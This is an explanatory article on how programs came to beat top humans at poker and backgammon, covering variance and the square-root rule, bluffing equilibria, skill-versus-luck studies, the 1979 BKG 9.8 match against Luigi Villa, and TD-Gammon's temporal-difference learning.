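# Superhuman play in poker, backgammon and other games of chance and hidden information

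## Chance, hidden information and how many games it takes to show skill

Computer programs play backgammon, poker and Stratego better than the best people. Backgammon players roll dice, Stratego players hide the ranks of their pieces, and poker combines a shuffled deck with cards that only their holder can see. The strongest player in such games is better on average but still loses often, so it takes many more games to show the difference in skill than it takes to show that a modern chess program beats a grandmaster. In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2018) tested their program Libratus against four professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player poker. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2019) tested a later program, Pluribus, over 10,000 hands at six-player tables.

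In games and elsewhere, a side that is stronger on average and gets ten thousand tries can lose some of them and still come out ahead. If it gets only one try, as a faction planning a coup usually does, its chance of losing that try matters most.

### Four games

These games differ in whether they involve chance, such as dice or a shuffle, and whether they hide information from players. Game theorists say a game has perfect information if all players can see its whole state, and hidden or imperfect information if some of the state is visible to only some of them. Chance and hidden information are separate properties, though people often lump them together. Backgammon has only chance, which comes from its dice, and Stratego has only hidden information.

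| | No chance in the rules | Chance in the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect information | Chess | Backgammon |
| Hidden information | Stratego | Poker |

Backgammon is a race in which two players roll dice to move fifteen pieces each around a board. Landing on an opponent's lone piece sends it back to the start, and the first player to take all their own pieces off the board wins. In no-limit Texas hold'em, the most common form of poker, each player gets two private cards, and up to five shared cards are dealt face up over four rounds of betting. The pot goes to the best five-card hand, or to the last player left if everyone else folds (gives up their hand). "No-limit" means that a player may bet everything in front of them on any turn. A forced bet called the big blind starts the betting, and wins and losses are counted in big blinds.

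A fuller version of this table, in lecture slides from the University of Washington, puts nuclear war in the same cell as poker, bridge and Scrabble, though war is harder to classify than Scrabble.

### Edge, scatter and the square-root rule

Suppose a player bets a dollar on each of a series of games and wins 55% of them. Out of every hundred games, she wins 55 dollars and loses 45, so she gains ten cents a game on average. This average gain per game against a given opponent is her edge. In any single game, though, she wins or loses a full dollar. The standard deviation, which describes how far single results typically fall from their average, is 99.5 cents. (It is the square root of the variance, which is the average of the squared distances from the average result, here 0.99.) The typical effect of luck on a single game is therefore about ten times as large as her edge.

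If she plays n games, her expected winnings grow in proportion to n, but the scatter in her total grows more slowly because good and bad luck partly cancel. The variances of independent games add up, so the variance of the total is n times that of one game, and the standard deviation is only √n times as large. The standard error of her average winnings per game, which measures the uncertainty in that average, is therefore the standard deviation of one game divided by √n. Halving it takes four times as many games.

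The central limit theorem, a basic result in statistics, adds that the total over many independent games comes close to a bell curve even when single results look nothing like one. Together these facts give a usable approximation:

chance of being ahead after n games ≈ Φ(edge × √n / standard deviation)

Φ, the Greek capital phi, stands for the share of a standard bell curve to the left of a given point. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) about 84%, Φ(2) about 98% and Φ(3) about 99.9%. The quantity in the brackets is the edge measured in standard errors.

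A player who wins 55% of her bets has a 55% chance of being ahead after one game. (The formula gives 54%, because it is rough for so short a series.) After 101 games, the quantity in the brackets is 0.1 × 10.05 / 0.995, or about 1.01, and her chance of being ahead is about 84%, which leaves the weaker player about one chance in six. After 1,001 games, the quantity is about 3.2, and her chance exceeds 99.9%. Halving the edge quadruples the number of games needed to reach the same chance of being ahead, so a player who wins 52.5% of her bets needs about 400 games to reach 84%.

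Real matches don't fully meet the rule's assumptions. Opponents learn and get tired, so the edge changes over time. In no-limit poker, a few hands in which both players bet everything can outweigh hundreds of small ones, so it takes more hands for the bell curve to fit well. The rule is still a good guide to how long a contest must run before its result means much, and the poker data below support this.

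### Why hidden information calls for bluffing

In any chess position, some move is at least as good as every other, even if the opponent knows in advance that it is coming. In poker, opponents can exploit a predictable player. If he bets heavily only with strong cards, attentive opponents fold every time, and if he bets heavily with everything, they call (match his bet) and take his money. Brown and Sandholm write in the Libratus paper that the value of an action depends on the probability with which a player takes it. The player therefore needs a mixed strategy, a rule that gives each possible move a probability and then picks one at random according to those probabilities.

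In *The Endgame in Poker*, Ferguson and Ferguson work out how often a player should bluff in a simplified game that resembles the last round of betting between two players. Both players put an equal stake, the ante, into the pot. Player I then draws a card that is a certain winner with probability P and a certain loser otherwise. Both players know P, but only Player I sees the card. If Player I checks (declines to bet), the player with the better hand wins the antes. If Player I bets, Player II can either fold and give up the antes or call, in which case the player with the better hand wins the whole pot.

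With a winning card, Player I should always bet, since betting can only increase the winnings. Deciding what to do with a losing card is harder. The Fergusons use the indifference principle from game theory: when an opponent is mixing between replies, a player chooses frequencies that leave the opponent nothing to gain by favouring one reply over another. With an ante of one dollar each, a bet of two dollars and P equal to one third, Player I should, by their formulas, bluff with one losing card in four, and Player II should call half the time.

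Neither player has a reason to change strategy. Player I now bets on half of all hands, and one bet in three is a bluff. When Player II calls, she risks two dollars to win the four already in the pot and wins one time in three, so she breaks even on average. If Player I checks with a losing card, he loses his one-dollar ante. If he bluffs, he gains a dollar the half of the time she folds and loses three dollars the half she calls, which is also an average loss of one dollar.

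If Player I never bluffs, Player II can fold to every bet, and Player I loses 33 cents a hand on average. If he bluffs with every losing card, she can call every bet, and he loses a dollar a hand on average. A strategy's exploitability is how much it loses on average, compared with perfect play, against the opponent best able to beat it. Bluffing with one losing card in four has an exploitability of zero.

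A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player wins exactly what the other loses, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy and alternates seats cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does. Suppose that when both players follow the equilibrium, the player in the first seat averages v per game and the player in the second seat averages minus v. If the opponent in the second seat changes strategy, she gains nothing, so the player in the first seat still averages at least v. By the same reasoning, he averages at least minus v when he takes the second seat. If he plays both seats equally often, these two minimums average to zero.

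The guarantee covers only the average result. In the Fergusons' game at the stakes above, two perfect players break even over time, yet Player I loses seven hands out of twelve. He mostly loses a dollar at a time and wins the money back when he has the winning card and Player II calls. He could not avoid those losing hands without losing more money elsewhere.

Equilibrium play doesn't guarantee a profit either. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose each option at random a third of the time, which breaks even on average against any opponent, even one who always plays rock. An equilibrium player has a better chance of profiting in poker because the game is so hard to play. Brown and Sandholm point out in the Pluribus paper that in complex games even working out how to tie against an equilibrium strategy may be difficult, and that the equilibrium player wins on average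 when opponents make mistakes.

With three or more players, the guarantee no longer holds. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many equilibria. If each player independently works out one and takes a place in it, the players will probably not be evenly spaced.

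Stratego has no dice, but good players have to mix their strategies so that opponents cannot predict where the strong pieces stand. This randomness makes results between the same two players vary from game to game, so the square-root rule applies to Stratego as it does to backgammon.

### Measuring skill against luck

Economists have had a practical reason to find out how large good players' edge is in real games, compared with the scatter in their results. Many countries ban or restrict games of chance but not games of skill, and their courts have disagreed for years about which kind of game poker is.

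Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2020), in *Measuring skill and chance in games*, measured how much skill a game involves by the standard deviation of its players' Elo ratings. In the Elo system, familiar from chess, the difference between two players' ratings determines their expected scores. A lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected score of 64%, with a draw counting as half a win. Everyone starts at zero, and after each match a player's rating changes by k × (actual score − expected score), so a surprising win raises it more than a predictable one. The economists chose k separately for each game so that the ratings predicted results as accurately as possible. In a game of pure luck, past results don't help predict future ones, so the best k is close to zero and the ratings stay close together, whereas in a game of skill they spread out.

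Their chess data covered about 4.25 million games by more than 230,000 players between 2000 and 2016. For two-player poker, they bought records of 191,704 no-limit hold'em tournaments with a $3.50 entry fee, and a European gaming website supplied 42,126 backgammon matches. For comparison, they also created an artificial game, "50%-chess", by replacing a random half of the chess results with coin flips (adjusted to allow for draws). The main comparison includes only regulars, players with at least 25 matches in the data. The last three columns of the table show how many matches a player one standard deviation better than the opponent must play to have more than a 75% chance of winning the majority.

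| Game | Standard deviation of ratings, regulars | Expected score of a player one standard deviation better | Matches, regulars | Matches, all players | Matches, players with 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 171.7 | 72.9% | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 50%-chess | 44.9 | 56.4% | 27 | 67 | 17 |
| Backgammon | 24.8 | 53.6% | 89 | 359 | 41 |
| Poker (two players) | 22.9 | 53.3% | 105 | 1,471 | 59 |

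On this measure, poker is like chess with about three in four results replaced by a coin flip, and backgammon scores only slightly higher. When a regular backgammon player from the top percentile meets one from the bottom percentile, the stronger player's expected score is 68.6%, compared with 99.3% in chess. Past results still predict future ones in every two-player game tested, including poker, which is evidence that poker involves skill. Professionals make a living from poker partly by playing a very large number of matches and partly by seeking out weak opponents. Pairs of poker players in the data differed in ability by 1.32 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.66 in chess.

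In the poker row, a "match" is a whole tournament that runs until one player holds all the chips. The last three columns show that the results depend heavily on which players are counted. The same poker data yield 59, 105 or 1,471 tournaments, and most of that variation comes from people who played too few times for their ratings to move far from zero. But the measure would depend on the population even with perfect data. Duersch and colleagues acknowledge that if every chess player in the world were equally good, their method would classify chess as a game of chance. A narrow spread of ratings may mean that luck outweighs ability in the game, or that the people who play it on a particular website are similar in ability. The gap between chess on the one hand and backgammon and poker on the other appears under every way of counting, which makes it much more trustworthy than any single number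 in the table.

In *Beyond Chance?*, Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder (2015) set out to find how many hands of poker it takes for skill to outweigh luck. They bought records of 76.9 million hands of online no-limit hold'em, played by more than 600,000 accounts over a year from late 2009, at tables with big blinds of $0.25, $2 and $10. To define the threshold, they treated who finishes ahead as decided either by skill alone or by a coin flip. If the two are equally likely, the better player finishes ahead 75% of the time, 50% through skill and 25% through the coin flip. Skill therefore predominates when the better player finishes ahead more than 75% of the time.

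To find that point they ranked everyone who had played at least 1,000 hands in the first six months and took the best 1% and the worst 1%. They then drew hands at random from what each group did in the *second* six months and compared the winnings, 25,000 times for every length of contest. The separation of the two periods matters, because a ranking and a result that came from the same hands would share the same luck. The better players were behind 47% of the time after 10 hands, 43% after 100, 29% after 1,000 and 4% after 10,000. They crossed the 75% line at 1,471 hands, roughly 20 to 25 hours at a single table. (The 1,471 in the table above is a coincidence and counts tournaments.)

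These results fit the square-root rule closely. The better group's edge over the worse one was 21.2 big blinds per 100 hands, or 0.212 per hand. A crossing point of 1,471 hands implies that the difference between the two players on a single hand has a standard deviation of about 12 big blinds, more than fifty times the edge. With these two numbers, the formula gives 43%, 29% and 4% for the three longer contests and comes within a percentage point of the result for the shortest.

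In the same data, a player's win rate in the first half of the year explained only about 2% of the variation in win rates in the second half. When the researchers pooled the hands of each percentile of players, giving each group more than two million hands in the first half, the share rose to 67%. Averaging over more hands reduced the noise that had hidden differences in skill.

As with the ratings, the number of hands depends on how unequal the players are. Comparing the best and worst tenths of players, instead of the best and worst hundredths, raises it from 1,471 to 6,512. Potter van Loon and colleagues think their estimate is too high, because the strong and weak players in the simulation mostly had not sat at the same tables, where the strong could have won money directly from the weak, and because the 1,000-hand minimum left out most beginners. They also say the estimate could be too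 low, because the simulation drew hands at random and so left out any tendency for good or bad results to come in runs.

None of these figures carries over directly to a match between a program and a champion, because the best and worst 1% of players in an online card room are much further apart in skill than players near the top of the game. If the edge were a tenth as large and results varied just as much, the stronger player would need a hundred times as many hands, about 147,000, to have a 75% chance of being ahead.

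## BKG 9.8 against Luigi Villa, 1979: the weaker player wins a short match

On 15 July 1979 in Monte Carlo, a backgammon program called BKG 9.8 beat Luigi Villa of Italy, who had won the world championship the day before. The program won a match to 7 points by 7–1 over five games. Each side had put up $2,500, and the winner took it all. Hans Berliner of Carnegie Mellon University, who developed the program, called the match the first time a program had beaten a world champion at any board or card game in *Computer Backgammon* (1980). But in *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion* (1980), he concluded that Villa was the better player.

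The program ran on a computer in Pittsburgh, linked by satellite to a robot in Monte Carlo. The robot had got tangled in the stage curtain at the opening ceremony, and during the match it rolled around and bumped into things. Berliner thought this might have kept Villa from taking the program seriously at first, though he added that even a world champion should take a match for $5,000 seriously. A human assistant rolled the program's dice so that spectators would trust the rolls.

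### The doubling cube

The program won four games but scored seven points, because backgammon players can raise the stakes during a game. A marker called the doubling cube shows the current stake. Before rolling, a player may offer to double the stake. The opponent can decline, ending the game and losing the current stake, or accept and play on for twice as much. Only the player who accepted the last double may offer the next one. A player who wins before the opponent has taken any pieces off the board scores a gammon, which is worth twice the current stake.

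If the stake is one point, a player who declines a double loses one point. A player who accepts plays for two points and, ignoring gammons and later doubles, gains 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2 points on average, where p is the chance of winning. This is better than losing one point whenever p is above 25%, so a player can be right to accept a double in a game they will probably lose.

| Game | Doubling | Points won | Score, BKG–Villa |
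|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BKG doubles, Villa accepts | BKG 2 | 2–0 |
| 2 | BKG doubles, Villa declines | BKG 1 | 3–0 |
| 3 | Villa doubles, BKG accepts and later redoubles | BKG 2 | 5–0 |
| 4 | Villa doubles, BKG declines | Villa 1 | 5–1 |
| 5 | Villa doubles, BKG accepts | BKG 2 | 7–1 |

The cube shortens matches because a few doubled games can decide one, but using it well also takes skill. In *Circular Circus*, an online discussion started by MK (2023), Axel Reichert described an experiment with GNU Backgammon, a later program with adjustable strength. He had its expert setting play its casual setting until the expert reached 1,000 points. The casual player scored 321 points without the cube but only 103 with it. When Reichert left the casual player's moves unchanged but gave it expert doubling, it scored 312.

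### Judging positions without looking ahead

Chess programs of the time searched through sequences of moves and replies. Backgammon has 21 different rolls and about 20 ways to play each, so every further turn multiplies the possibilities by about 400. BKG 9.8 listed the legal moves for its roll, scored each resulting position, and played the move with the highest score, with almost no searching ahead.

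BKG rated a position by adding up features, such as the safety of the pieces, the strength of a blockade and the lead in the race, each multiplied by a weight. In the first version the weights were fixed, so they could reflect only each feature's average importance. Berliner then sorted positions into classes with separate formulas, but the program misjudged positions near the borders between classes. In the version that played Villa, the weights changed gradually with the state of the game. This version scored about 61% of the points against its predecessor, and Berliner considered a 60% edge in backgammon "quite extreme".

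BKG 9.8 still had obvious weaknesses. In *Programming Computers to Play Backgammon*, Woolsey and Goulding (1982) blamed two of its poor plays on its lack of look-ahead. In one, it arranged its pieces safely for the coming turn, but many of its possible next rolls would then force it to break up an important defensive or blocking point. They thought any good human player would have seen the danger.

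### Better play and better dice

Berliner reviewed the games afterwards and judged that eight of the program's 73 unforced moves were not the best available, ranging from doubtful to obviously bad. He also gave the program Villa's 80 unforced decisions, and it chose Villa's move 51 times. Of the other 29, Berliner thought the program's choice was clearly better once and clearly worse seven times, and he did not feel strong enough as a player to judge the remaining 21. He found no serious errors by Villa, although the experts watching thought Villa should have accepted the double in game 2.

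Most of the program's bad moves made little difference to its chances, but two mistakes could have hurt it badly, and luck at the end of game 3 saved it. Villa had built a strong position in that game and doubled. The experts thought the program should have declined, but it accepted. Villa was on his way to winning when bad rolls forced him to leave a lone piece exposed, and a second one two rolls later. The program hit the second one and won. If Villa had won the doubled game, the score would have been 3–2 instead of 5–0.

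The program was luckier still in game 5. It had been keeping pieces back in Villa's home area to try to hit one of his. After rolling a pair of twos, it gave up that defence and ran for home, although it was well behind in the race. Over each player's next 12 turns, it outrolled Villa by 31 pips (a pip is one step on the board). Berliner gave the standard deviation of a single roll as 4.3 pips, so the difference over 24 rolls has a standard deviation of 4.3 × √24, or about 21 pips. A swing this large in the program's favour should happen about 7% of the time. Even then, the program had only about a 20% chance of winning the game. It rolled a double six, took off its last four pieces and won the match.

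Berliner praised the decision to run. Cooke (1980), in *The Computers*, thought it a bad mistake, because it left the program 35 pips behind with Villa to roll and gave up most of its chances of hitting him. Cooke added that winning the race did not justify the play. Marty Storer, replying to Juhnke (1991) in *Computer Backgammon*, also called the move a blunder. He suspected that the lucky race had influenced Berliner's opinion of it, and that the program had made more mistakes than Berliner counted. Berliner was judging his own program and was by his own account not a top player, so his count of eight errors is probably too low, and correcting it would widen the gap in Villa's favour.

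### One chance in three

Few people expected the program to win, but the odds against it were not long. Bookmakers in Monte Carlo offered 3 to 2 on the program and 1 to 2 on Villa. A two-dollar bet on the program would win three dollars, so it would break even if the program had a 40% chance of winning. The same calculation gives Villa 67%, for a total of 107%, because bookmakers build in a profit. Scaling the total down to 100% gives the program a 37.5% chance. Paul Magriel, a former world champion who had helped with the program, put its chances at 35 to 40%, which Berliner thought too generous.

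Berliner estimated that a good intermediate player would have about one chance in three of winning a 7-point match against a world-class opponent, and a much smaller chance in a match to 25. He rated his program as an advanced intermediate player, so by his estimate its victory was only mildly surprising.

A rating formula from the online server FIBS (the First Internet Backgammon Server) shows what his estimate would mean for matches of other lengths. It adapts the Elo system. If D is the rating gap between two players and n is the number of points needed to win the match, then:

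chance that the favourite wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D√n/2000))

Lawrence, who wrote a small program to explore the formula, copied the formula from the server's help text in July 1995. In chess the exponent is −D/400, so a rating gap has the same effect in a 25-point backgammon match as in a single game of chess, and less effect in shorter matches.

If the weaker player has a one-in-three chance, the favourite's odds are 2 to 1, so 10^(D√7/2000) must equal 2. The rating gap, D, is therefore about 228 points. With the same gap, the chances at different match lengths are as follows.

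| Points needed to win the match | Weaker player's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 1 | 43% |
| 3 | 39% |
| 7 | 33% |
| 15 | 27% |
| 25 | 21% |

By the same formula, the match would have to go to about 126 points for the weaker player's chance to fall to 5%. These figures follow from Berliner's estimate of one in three if the formula holds. They don't prove that the estimate was right for Villa and the program, since neither had a FIBS rating in 1979.

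The formula is a rough guide. Peter Ellis, who reproduces it in freerangestats.info's *Simulating backgammon players' Elo ratings* (2015), doubts that the square root has a strong theoretical basis, because the doubling cube complicates the link between match length and the chance of winning. In 1998, Jim Williams compared the formula with the results of about 40,000 FIBS matches, in a post that MK quotes. For each match length, he found the value of n that made the formula fit best. One-point and three-point matches both behaved like matches to 1.6 points, and five-point matches like matches to 2.1. The favourite's advantage grew with match length, but far more slowly than the formula predicts.

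Chow (2023) discusses a later set of 19,000 matches in which match length hardly mattered between 5 and 17 points. If those data are reliable, he estimates, a player he corresponded with would have about a 43% chance against a much stronger opponent in either a 5-point or an 11-point match. He thinks the most plausible explanation is that errors have little effect on a player's chances of winning until the match is nearly over, but he acknowledges that the data's compilers may have measured skill wrongly.

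Longer matches must eventually reduce the weaker player's chances, at least when the gap in skill is large. In Reichert's experiments, the expert setting won all twenty 64-point matches against the casual setting. How fast the weaker player's chances shrink is much less certain. If Williams's results extend to longer matches, a player with one chance in three at 7 points would have more than the 21% chance at 25 points shown in the table.

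### How much the win proved

Suppose that, before the match, an observer thought the program was equally likely to be as good as Villa, with a 50% chance of beating him, or a good intermediate player, with a 33% chance. The program's win is 1.5 times as likely in the first case, so the observer should raise the probability that it was Villa's equal from 50% to 60%. A win in a 25-point match, where the intermediate player's chance is 21% (see the table), would have raised it to about 70%. The lopsided score adds only a little more evidence, because one doubled game can move the score by two points or more.

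The match produced only five game results, but it gave Berliner more than 150 decisions to examine. These were better evidence of who was stronger, and they suggested it was Villa. The program's earlier record also suggested this. In May 1979, its previous version entered a small tournament for intermediate players in California, won two matches and lost the third. Berliner wrote that he would have learned much more about its strength from a longer series or several short ones.

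The title also did not guarantee that Villa was the best player in the world. Storer noted that backgammon's "World Champion" was the winner of an annual tournament in Monte Carlo. Villa won the final, a match to 25 points, after trailing 13–21 (Robertie, 1980, *1979 Monte Carlo World Championship*). Even if BKG 9.8 had clearly outplayed him over hundreds of games, it might still have been weaker than some of the players he beat or never met that week. TD-Gammon, in the 1990s, was the first program with a serious claim to play as well as the best humans.

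The $5,000 prize, though, went to the winner of a single match, so a weaker player with one chance in three could still win it. Strong backgammon players prefer long matches because the weaker player is less likely to win them. A contributor to the discussion that Juhnke started remarked that experts like to play to 11 or 17 points and are careful with the cube.

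## TD-Gammon and the backgammon programs after it

Berliner had chosen by hand the features that BKG 9.8 used to evaluate a position. Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, wanted a program that learned from data how to evaluate positions. His first attempt, Neurogammon, learned from recorded games by experts and won the backgammon championship at the 1989 International Computer Olympiad. But a program that imitates experts also picks up their mistakes, and *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) pointed out that experts had abandoned many beliefs that nearly all of them once held. His next program, TD-Gammon, learned by playing against itself.

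### Correcting each estimate by the next one

TD-Gammon evaluates positions with a neural network, a formula with thousands of adjustable numbers called weights. The input is the number of pieces each side has on each point of the board. A middle layer of "hidden units" combines these numbers, and the output is an estimate of how the game will end. The simplest version of such a network has one output, the chance that White will win. TD-Gammon has four, which give each side's chances of an ordinary win and of a gammon.

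TD-Gammon chooses its moves much as BKG 9.8 did, except that the network rates the positions. During training, the same network plays both sides.

The hard part is deciding how to change the weights, because a normal game lasts 50 to 60 moves and the result doesn't show which of them were good. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton described in 1988, uses each estimate to correct the ones before it. Suppose the network gives White a 60% chance of winning and then, one roll and move later, a 70% chance. The later estimate is based on more of the game, so the method raises the earlier one towards it.

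The rule, as it appears in Tesauro's *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, can be written out like this:

change in weights = α × (Pₜ₊₁ − Pₜ) × (∇Pₜ + λ∇Pₜ₋₁ + λ²∇Pₜ₋₂ + …)

Pₜ is the network's estimate at step t, so the first bracket is the difference between one estimate and the next (0.1 in the example). The gradient, ∇Pₜ, lists for each weight how much Pₜ would rise if that weight increased slightly. Adding a small multiple of the gradient to the weights therefore raises the estimate. The learning rate, α, keeps each change small, and Tesauro set it to 0.1.

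The last setting, λ, controls how far back the correction reaches. Tesauro used 0.7, which gives the estimate one step back 70% of the full correction, the one before that 49%, and the one ten steps back about 3%. If λ is 0, the rule corrects only the latest estimate. If λ is 1, the differences between successive estimates add up over the game, so the rule in effect pulls every estimate towards the final result.

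When the game ends, the actual result replaces Pₜ₊₁, with 1 for a White win and 0 for a Black win. Without this step, the network's estimates could agree with each other and all be wrong.

The first networks started with random weights and played terribly. Their games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, and they won about 1% of the time against Gammontool, a Sun Microsystems program that human experts would beat about 75% of the time. After a few thousand games, the networks had learned to hit exposed pieces and protect their own. They needed tens of thousands of games to learn more sophisticated ideas.

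The best network without built-in knowledge of strategy played 200,000 training games, which took two weeks on an IBM workstation. It beat Gammontool in 66.2% of games, while the best network that Tesauro had trained on experts' choices won 59.4%. He then had the two networks play 10,000 games against each other, and the self-taught one won 55%. The standard error over that many games is half a percentage point, so luck is not a plausible explanation. When Tesauro looked at the self-taught network's weights, he found that one hidden unit seemed to have learned to measure the lead in the race and another the prospects of an attack.

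Adding Neurogammon's hand-designed features made the network stronger. After more than 300,000 training games, it beat Gammontool 73% of the time. Networks of this kind became TD-Gammon 1.0. Version 2.0 had more training and looked ahead to the opponent's possible rolls and replies. By version 3.0, the program had trained on nearly 1.5 million games.

Tesauro was surprised that the program played so well when its estimates of a position's value were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more. The best move is often better than the alternatives by less than that. But the positions the program compares on any one turn are nearly alike, so its estimates for them are all off by about the same amount, and it still tends to rank them correctly.

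### Why dice helped

A program that plays only itself can settle into a narrow style and never reach the positions that would expose the style's flaws. Researchers had seen this happen in checkers and Go. In backgammon, the dice force the program to explore, because different rolls lead to different positions even if it never changes how it plays a given roll.

The dice also help end games. Backgammon pieces move only forwards unless an opponent hits them, so even random players finish eventually. Two random players in a game without chance could repeat the same moves forever and never produce a result to learn from.

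The dice also make the estimates easier to learn. A small change to a backgammon position usually changes the probability of winning only a little, and neural networks fit gradual changes more easily than sudden jumps. In chess, moving one pawn can turn a winning position into a losing one. Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver add that backgammon is quick to play, which made hundreds of thousands of training games practical. It is therefore hard to tell how much of TD-Gammon's success came from the learning method rather than the choice of game.

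Dice can help learning, but Tesauro had warned that large swings from one step to the next could make it difficult. If White rolls a double six, the next estimate jumps, and the rule raises the previous estimate even if it was correct before the roll. Such false corrections tend to cancel out over many games, and the program could play as many as it needed.

### Four series against experts

In October 1991, Bill Robertie, a two-time world champion, spent most of a day playing 31 games against TD-Gammon. He won 18 and lost 13. If the two had been equally good, he would have had about a one in four chance of winning at least 18. In *Learning from the Machine* (1993), Robertie estimated that an expert like himself would do well to average 0.20 to 0.25 points a game against the program. The network he played used Neurogammon's features, so he was wrong to write that it had no human knowledge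 built in. That was true only of the earlier experiments.

TD-Gammon's main results against people are below. The 31 games were presumably part of the first series.

| Version | Opponents | Games | Net points | Points per game | Standard error per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | Robertie, Paul Magriel, Malcolm Davis | 51 | −13 | −0.25 | 0.42 |
| 2.0 (1992) | Kit Woolsey, Kent Goulding, Joe Sylvester and others | 38 | −7 | −0.18 | 0.49 |
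| 2.1 (by 1995) | Robertie | 40 | −1 | −0.03 | 0.47 |
| 3.0 (1998) | Davis | 100 | −8 | −0.08 | 0.30 |

The results in the first three rows come from Tesauro. In the third series, Robertie trailed until he went ahead in the last game. The 1998 series took place over three days at an artificial intelligence conference. *TD-Gammon* (2017), in the *Encyclopedia of Machine Learning and Data Mining*, gives the same score and describes the opponent as the world champion.

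The standard errors are based on an assumed standard deviation of 3 points per game. One player found a variance of 8.4 in several hundred of his own games. Because others had similar figures, he suggested 9 as a rule of thumb, which gives a standard deviation of 3. The true figure depends on how the players use the doubling cube. When a program with an eccentric doubling strategy played 1,000 games against GNU Backgammon, the standard deviation was 139 points.

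With a standard deviation of 3 points per game, the total over 100 games has a standard deviation of 3 × √100, or 30 points, about four times the eight-point loss. Two equally good players would finish at least eight points apart about four times in five. The 95% confidence interval for the program's true average runs from a loss of 0.67 points per game to a gain of 0.51, so the series could not show whether Davis or the program was better.

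The result against Davis does rule out a weak program. According to Tesauro, most commercial programs of the mid-1990s would lose well over a point a game to world-class players. A program that bad would have lost more than 100 points to Davis on average, with about a one in a thousand chance of losing eight or fewer.

The apparent improvement in results from version 1.0 to version 2.1 is much smaller than the standard errors. Even over all four series combined, TD-Gammon lost 29 points in 229 games, an average of 0.13 points a game with a standard error of 0.20. A player with an edge of 0.1 points a game would need about 3,600 games to have a 98% chance of finishing ahead, or nearly four months of play at 31 games a day.

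### Judging decisions instead of results

Experts could judge the program's strength better from its moves than from its scores. Robertie thought version 2.1 was within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best human players and would be the favourite in a long session, because it never got tired or careless. He put BKG 0.3 to 0.4 points per game behind world-class players. Woolsey, then one of the highest-rated players in the world, thought TD-Gammon's positional judgment was far better than his own. He thought people still had an advantage in technical positions where they could calculate the best play, such as when bringing pieces home past an opponent who still holds a point there.

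Woolsey used rollouts as well as his own judgment to check the difficult decisions in dozens of games. In a rollout, a program plays a position to the end many times with different dice rolls to estimate a side's equity, the average number of points it can expect to win from that position. According to *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, each playout counts for 1, 2 or 3 points, positive or negative, depending on who wins and whether the win is ordinary, a gammon or a backgammon (a rare triple win).

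An analyst compares two moves by rolling out the position after each. Since every playout wins or loses at least one point, the standard deviation in an even position is at least 1 point. After 10,000 playouts of each move, the standard error of the difference between them is at least 0.014 points. That is precise enough to detect a mistake of a tenth of a point, but many moves differ by less.

A rollout can also be wrong because the program plays badly. Tesauro reported that in most ordinary positions, experts trusted rollouts even by programs of intermediate strength, because the program makes mistakes for both sides and after both of the moves being compared. But in a newsgroup post, Woolsey (1995) advised skepticism about rollouts by Expert Backgammon, an older commercial program, because it might be playing the position very badly.

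Once a program can estimate the equity lost by each mistake, it can calculate a player's error rate, which is the average equity lost per decision. A long match contains hundreds of decisions, so the error rate is a much better measure of a player's skill than the final score.

The same equities make it possible to measure luck. Suppose a player is about to roll and her equity, averaged over all possible rolls, is 0.10. She rolls a double six, which would raise it to 0.55 with the best play. The roll was worth 0.45 points of luck. The program described in GNU Backgammon's *Luck analysis* marks a roll as lucky if it gains between 0.3 and 0.6 points, and as very lucky above that. If she then chooses a move that leaves her equity at 0.50, she has made an error of 0.05. Over a whole game, the equities satisfy a simple equation:

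final result − starting equity = net luck + net skill

A player's net luck is their own luck minus their opponent's, and net error is calculated the same way. Subtracting net luck from the result gives a much less noisy measure of who played better. Poker researchers use a related adjustment called AIVAT.

A luck adjustment doesn't favour either player on average, even if the program that calculates it misjudges positions. Luck is the difference between the equity after one roll and the average equity over all possible rolls, so it averages zero whatever equities the program uses. Poor equities only leave more noise in the result. Error rates can be biased, because the program counts a person's move as a mistake even when it is better than the program's own choice. Comparing people with programs by error rate tends to favour the program, particularly if the same program plays the moves and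 judges them.

After the 1998 series, Tesauro and Davis both analysed the games at length. Tesauro wrote that the analysis was not definitive but suggested that TD-Gammon might have played at a superhuman level, apart from one terrible mistake in game 16, when it redoubled the stake to 8. The mistake cost it 0.9 points of equity and, he thought, probably the match. Tesauro was judging his own program, as Berliner had with BKG, but Davis, its opponent, largely agreed with him.

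### What experts learned

Rollouts soon changed how people played. Backgammon players number the points from their own home area, so their rearmost two pieces start on the 24 point. For 30 years, nearly all experts had used the 1 in an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 to move a piece from the 6 point to the 5 point. This left the piece exposed, but if the opponent didn't hit it, the player could quickly build a strong position. In 1992, Robertie published a TD-Gammon rollout that favoured moving one of the rear pieces from 24 to 23 instead. A few top players tried this and did well in tournaments. By 1995, according to Tesauro, the old move had almost disappeared from tournament play.

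A few good tournament results are weak evidence for an opening move because they depend so much on luck. The rollout was better evidence, although TD-Gammon was playing out positions that its own evaluation favoured.

In the final of the 1988 World Cup, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled a double four and made a play that three world-class commentators approved, including Robertie and Goulding. TD-Gammon would have played two of the four moves differently, advancing two rear pieces from the 21 point to the 17 point instead of moving two others from 11 to 7. In its rollout, this change gained nearly a tenth of a point. Experts concluded that the 17 point was a much better defensive position than most of them had realised.

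### Today's engines and a top player's chances

IBM had no plans to sell TD-Gammon, but other developers used the same approach. In a 1995 post, Woolsey called JellyFish by far the best program on the market. Later programs included Snowie, the free GNU Backgammon and the commercial eXtreme Gammon. The early programs had TD-Gammon's weaknesses as well as its strengths. *The neural net backgammon programs*, an overview on satirist.org, rates the best of them world-class and excellent at positional judgment but less skilled in technical positions.

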